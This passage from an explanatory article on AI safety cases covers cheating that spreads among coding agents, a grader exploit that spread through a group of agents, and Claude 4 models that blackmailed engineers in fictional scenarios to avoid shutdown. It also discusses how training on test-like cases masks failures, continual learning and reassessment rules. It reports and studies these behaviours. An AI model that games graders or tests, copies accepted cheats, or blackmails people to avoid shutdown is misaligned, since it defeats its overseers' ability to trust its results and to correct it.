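A developer who tested only lone agents would expect about 7% of them to cheat. If half the agents in a team see an accepted cheat and the rest see only honest work, the rate is about 49%. It may then rise further, because each new cheat can enter the record. Adding one sentence to the instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, also made a large difference. With an empty record, 30 of 68 agents cheated with that sentence and 4 of 68 without it. The comparison is imperfect because the agents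 given the sentence worked alone, while the others belonged to teams.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of this gap may be due to warnings that honest agents posted in half of the experiment, which reduced both cheating and the number of agents with a cheating neighbour. The spread of cheating also depended strongly on the task, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

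Rejecting cheats did not fully stop agents from copying them. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. A safety case could be accurate about the reviewer's catch rate and still be wrong that a caught cheat does no further harm.

The results do not apply equally to all models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. But cheating has also spread without a planted cheat. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematics problems. They had solved 37 correctly when one agent found a flaw in the automatic grader. Within 27 minutes the exploit had spread through the group, and the grader had accepted answers to the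 other 34.

Messages between agents may become a much larger share of production data. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page says it is plausible that agents will interact with each other more than people interact with agents or with other people, though how this will look at scale is very uncertain.

### Training on cases like the test

A good test result is also weak evidence if the developer has trained the model on cases very similar to the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, after Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down.

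They attribute the problem largely to gaps in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model used no tools. This was sufficient while people mainly chatted with the models, but it did not prepare the models to work as agents, and the training did not change quickly enough when people began using them that way.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations like those in the tests. Misbehaviour in the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had received such training, almost never chose blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations unlike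 its training.

Such a result is particularly misleading in a safety case, because the training removes the failures from the test without removing them from real use. This is similar to reusing a test set after studying its failures, except that the developer trains the model on imitations of the test.

Training the model to advise users who faced ethical dilemmas carried over better. The model improved as much on the test with about 1/28 as much training text, and it did better in the audits. Evidence from unfamiliar situations can therefore be obtained, and it is worth more than passing the original test again.

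Kutasov and colleagues also found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in one test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Companies often give a model a new name when they build it into a product. A safety case that relies on tests under the original name would need evidence that the new name does not change the model's behavior.

### Models that learn during deployment

The calculations in earlier sections assume that the model stays the same while its inputs change. *A Structured Approach* contrasts aircraft software, which is frozen after certification, with AI systems that keep changing through retraining, new data and new tools. A company may not control these changes, because the supplier of the underlying model can update it without notice. The owner of the system for reviewing bids might then have evidence about a model that is no longer in use.

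A safety case cannot assume a frozen model if the model adjusts its own weights during use. If the model changes after every use, the 30,000 failure-free uses supporting a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 come from 30,000 slightly different models, none of which is the model that will handle the next use. The developer needs a further claim that learning does not make the model less safe, supported by evidence about the learning process.

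A model that keeps learning from its users is harder to assess if each user has a separate copy. A million copies can develop in a million different ways, and each is used too little to give a meaningful estimate of rare failures. Also, if the model learns every day and a full assessment takes two weeks, the results always describe an older version.

A system with fixed weights can still behave as if it has learned, because it keeps earlier messages or notes. In Vaid's experiments, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem after seeing a cheat accepted earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. The gap narrowed to 39% versus 32% when a fresh agent received only the earlier agent's notes. It is not known whether a cheat that enters shared memory or training data would have a lasting effect.

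The result suggests that developers can control stored text more easily than learned weights, because they can read it, delete it or start a new conversation. They could also stop a model from learning between assessments, or limit how much it can change before it must pass the tests again. Either restriction keeps the safety evidence valid for longer but reduces the benefit of learning.

### When developers have to reassess a model

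Developers set out their own procedures in safety frameworks. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists the versions for that month, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 and the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

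Both policies covered more than the release of new models. Anthropic's called for a new comprehensive assessment after a large increase in capability, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and in methods for drawing out a model's abilities. The six-month rule addressed the possibility that outside progress can weaken an inability argument. OpenAI's framework also covered significant changes in how the company deployed an existing model, such as letting users fine-tune it, if those changes made the earlier reports inapplicable. But these were mostly changes OpenAI chose to make, so it is unclear whether a gradual shift in users' requests would have counted.

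The European Union has a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to the most capable models and sets several triggers:

- Developers run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, based for example on time, computing power, the number of people with access or the tools available to the model.
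- They monitor the model after release, using sources such as user feedback, incident reports and privacy-preserving analysis of its inputs and outputs.
- They review their whole framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that it has been "materially undermined". One example is a safeguard that has become much less effective.
- They repeat the full risk assessment when the reasons for accepting a model's risks no longer hold. Under Measure 7.6, a material change in how people use the model can be enough.

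The code therefore comes closer to covering drift than the AI Act's rules for high-risk products do. A new type of attack could trigger a reassessment even if the developer had changed nothing. But the code does not define "materially" numerically, and the developer usually has to judge whether a change qualifies.

The code is voluntary, and developers can show compliance in other ways. The underlying rules have applied to new models since August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers would begin on 2 August 2026.

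### Are these really safety cases?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI uses the term from safety engineering without adopting enough of the method. The founding papers in this area justify safety cases by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. That justification fails if AI developers leave out the practices those industries rely on.

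Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that most proposals for advanced AI concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, whereas a traditional safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Under these proposals, the argument for safety is that tests found no unacceptable danger. The researchers contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and not simply because they did not crash in tests. They also want developers to identify hazards systematically, record them in a log and state which risks remain.

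Evidence from design decisions can stay valid for longer than a test result when production data drifts. If a developer removes information about dangerous materials from the training data, no new style of prompt can recover it, although a retrieved document might supply it. Feakins and colleagues accept that developers cannot remove all such information from very large data sets. They therefore propose an argument with separate branches for controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

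Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the work they criticise includes continuous monitoring after release, and that parts of it briefly discuss the rest of a system's life. *A Structured Approach* explains that it relies so much on tests because AI developers cannot list every hazard in advance. Engineers specify what an aircraft component should do, but AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. Feakins and colleagues respond to the general point that AI is new by arguing that many lessons from safety engineering still apply, though they concede that some of its quantitative methods may not.

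The two positions are largely compatible. Developers may have to rely on tests for much of their evidence, but they still need a process for detecting when the results are no longer valid. The review behind *A Structured Approach* suggests that this process is often missing, since at most 10% of its 112 studies link claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment. Those studies also cover other kinds of AI and some older safety engineering.

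Other critics doubt that safety cases are the right tool. Feakins and colleagues report Greenblatt's argument that safety cases harm reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues object that a developer could stop testing after producing one convincing argument. Feakins and colleagues reply that these criticisms describe safety cases done badly, which engineers call "paper safety". In their view, a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development and continuing to evaluate after release. That answers the objection in principle, but it does not show that companies competing to release models would maintain their safety cases this carefully.

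*A Structured Approach* recommends continuous updating, as in the dynamic safety cases described earlier, but acknowledges that live systems can produce too much evidence to process, that revising an argument automatically is computationally complex, and that there are no common standards or robust tools for the work. Even a modest system could overwhelm its reviewers with false alarms. If its safety case has 1,000 indicators and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, the team has to investigate about ten a day.
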